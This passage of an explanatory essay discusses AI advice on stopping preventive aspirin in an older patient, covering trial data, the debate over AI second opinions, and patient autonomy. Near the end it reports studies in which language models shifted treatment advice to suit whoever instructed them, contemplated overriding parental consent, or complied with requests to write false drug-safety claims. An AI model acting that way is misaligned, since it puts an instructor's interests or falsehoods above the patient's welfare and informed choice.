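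| Major bleeding of any kind, including the brain | 38 | 28 |

The difference in ischaemic strokes could be due to chance. If it was real, aspirin prevented 2 of these strokes per 1,000 people and caused 10 major bleeds, 3 of them in or around the brain. The benefit and harm would balance for someone who considered an ischaemic stroke about five times as bad as a major bleed. The woman's age and earlier bleed probably raise her own risk of bleeding.

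Only about 11% of ASPREE participants had taken aspirin regularly before, so the trial mainly shows what happens when people start. Sundström and colleagues (2017) followed Swedish aspirin users and found that, among those without known cardiovascular disease, people who stopped had a 28% higher rate of cardiovascular events than those who continued. Some may have stopped because they were already getting ill. The task force behind the 2022 advice suggests in its supporting text that people consider stopping at around 75, and the 2023 Beers Criteria suggest that doctors consider deprescribing aspirin in older people who take it only for prevention.

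| Proposal | Likely advice | What the system would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the guideline exactly | None, if the rules cover only starting aspirin; "consider stopping", if they include the Beers Criteria | Her age, and whether she has any cardiovascular disease |
| Name the exceptions | Guidance favours considering stopping, and her bleed strengthens the case; continue if she has had a stent or a stroke | Her full history, and a doctor to confirm it |
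| Ask or decline | No recommendation until she explains why she started | Her original reason, details of the bleed, and her other medicines |
| Estimate her benefit and harm | Probably stop, with a wide margin of error | Her risks of stroke and bleeding, the effect of stopping at 82, and how she compares the outcomes |
| Learn from outcomes | Nothing reliable yet | What happened to similar people who stopped or continued, preferably in a trial |

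Four of the proposals lean towards stopping aspirin or could do so, but one missing fact might reverse the advice. She has never had a heart attack, but she could still have cardiovascular disease. If she started aspirin after a brief "mini-stroke" 15 years ago, she takes it to prevent another one, and the evidence for continuing is much stronger. An irregular pulse could be a sign of atrial fibrillation, and people with that condition often need a stronger blood thinner instead of aspirin.

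The system should therefore first ask why she takes it. If there is no such reason, it can give the current guidance and use the trial figures to explain it. Asking takes her doctor a minute or two, while she could lose a drug she needs if the system applies a strict rule to an incomplete record.

### Better informed than any doctor?

This leaves open whose judgement should prevail. At a summit on 29 September 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI could give a second opinion better informed than any doctor's. Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026), a critical commentary, quotes his reasoning that AI can review a patient's record that may be a thousand pages long, while a doctor with six minutes can't. He also said that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny".

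A spokesperson for Kennedy's department later described a more modest aim, telling Perrone that AI should help people understand their health data, compare it with the evidence and "make better decisions with their doctors".

Six physician organisations replied the day after Kennedy spoke, without naming him. They represent family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians, internists, surgeons and the profession as a whole. Littrell (2026) reports in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* that they argued such claims diminish doctors' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. Doctors ask questions, learn about each patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the care they give. The organisations welcomed AI as a source of new tools but objected to "pitting physicians against technology".

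Kennedy is right that doctors often lack time to read a long record, and a second reader could catch what they miss. But even a very good model can't learn from the record what nobody wrote down, such as why the frail 80-year-old in the NHS study had stopped taking her heart drugs.

Doctors can adapt care to the individual, but the physicians' case also has a gap, because the evidence on overrides doesn't show that doctors' exceptions usually help. The statement, as Littrell quotes it, doesn't address this. Both sides have interests at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor the summit, where sponsors paid up to $300,000, and the organisations represent people whose work AI might replace.

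Emanuel disagrees with parts of both positions. He expects AI to outperform doctors at many of their tasks, but he told Perrone that Kennedy doesn't understand how AI works. He argued that a patient who consults AI is getting medical expertise, because AI draws on the medical literature. Wachter likewise expects AI to reinforce mainstream recommendations more than the contrarian views Kennedy often favours. If they are right, people who turn to AI to avoid expert advice will mostly get the same advice.

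Littrell reports that Kennedy also attributed a stronger claim to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that doctors now commit malpractice if they don't consult AI before making a diagnosis or writing a prescription. This goes further than current law, under which following non-standard AI advice can make a doctor liable. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 81% of nearly 1,700 doctors used AI in their work, but that doesn't mean they consult it before every prescription. Richard Anderson, who runs a malpractice insurer, told a *Medical Economics* podcast that he expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, but at different times in different places.

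### The patient's own authority

Neither the doctor nor the AI has the final decision, because an adult who is able to decide can refuse a treatment even if the guideline, the doctor and the AI all recommend it. The right to demand a treatment is weaker. In *Burke* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held that a patient can't require a doctor to provide treatment the doctor considers inappropriate. This distinction hardly matters for aspirin, since the 82-year-old can buy it without a prescription, and if she ought to stop taking it, someone has to persuade her.

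Patients' priorities can differ from those of the doctors who write guidelines and grade AI. Devereaux and colleagues (2001) asked 61 patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation and 63 doctors how many extra serious bleeds they would accept from warfarin in exchange for the strokes it prevents. Over two years of treatment, the patients would accept 17.4 extra bleeds per 100 people on average, compared with 10.3 for the doctors. A model that learned its priorities from doctors might therefore give too little weight to a patient's fear of a stroke.

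Few studies seem to have tested directly whether a model's treatment advice changes by the right amount when a patient states a preference. Related experiments give reasons for concern:

- Kun-Hsing Yu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 about growth hormone for a short boy. It supported treatment when they told it to act as his specialist and opposed it when they told it to act for his insurer. The facts were the same, so the instructions had determined whose interests came first.
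- Soffer and colleagues (2025) altered a familiar ethics case in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child. In the new version the parents had already agreed, but some models still discussed overriding their refusal.
- Shan Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write that people should avoid a brand-name drug and take its generic equivalent instead, on the false ground that the brand was unsafe and the other drug was different. The three OpenAI models complied every time.

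So a model may take its priorities from whoever wrote its instructions, miss what the patient wants, or agree with a mistaken belief. The last is a particular risk with the woman on aspirin, because her wish to avoid a stroke may come with an assumption that aspirin protects her from one. The system should accept the wish but tell her that, in people without cardiovascular disease, the trial found no clear reduction in strokes and more bleeding around the brain. Checking her blood pressure and pulse would probably do more to help her avoid a stroke.

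If she later develops dementia, someone else may have to decide for her. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) pooled 16 studies and found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues (2024) have proposed training a language model on a person's own writings to predict such choices. Such a model might help a family that doesn't know what she would want, but a prediction isn't consent, and her old emails may not show how she would feel about bleeding at 88.

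It is better to ask the patient, who can decide for herself, and to record her answer with the reason and the date. If she hears the figures and still wants to continue, the next doctor should be able to see that she made an informed choice, and the software should stop repeating the warning. It should raise the question again if she has another bleed.
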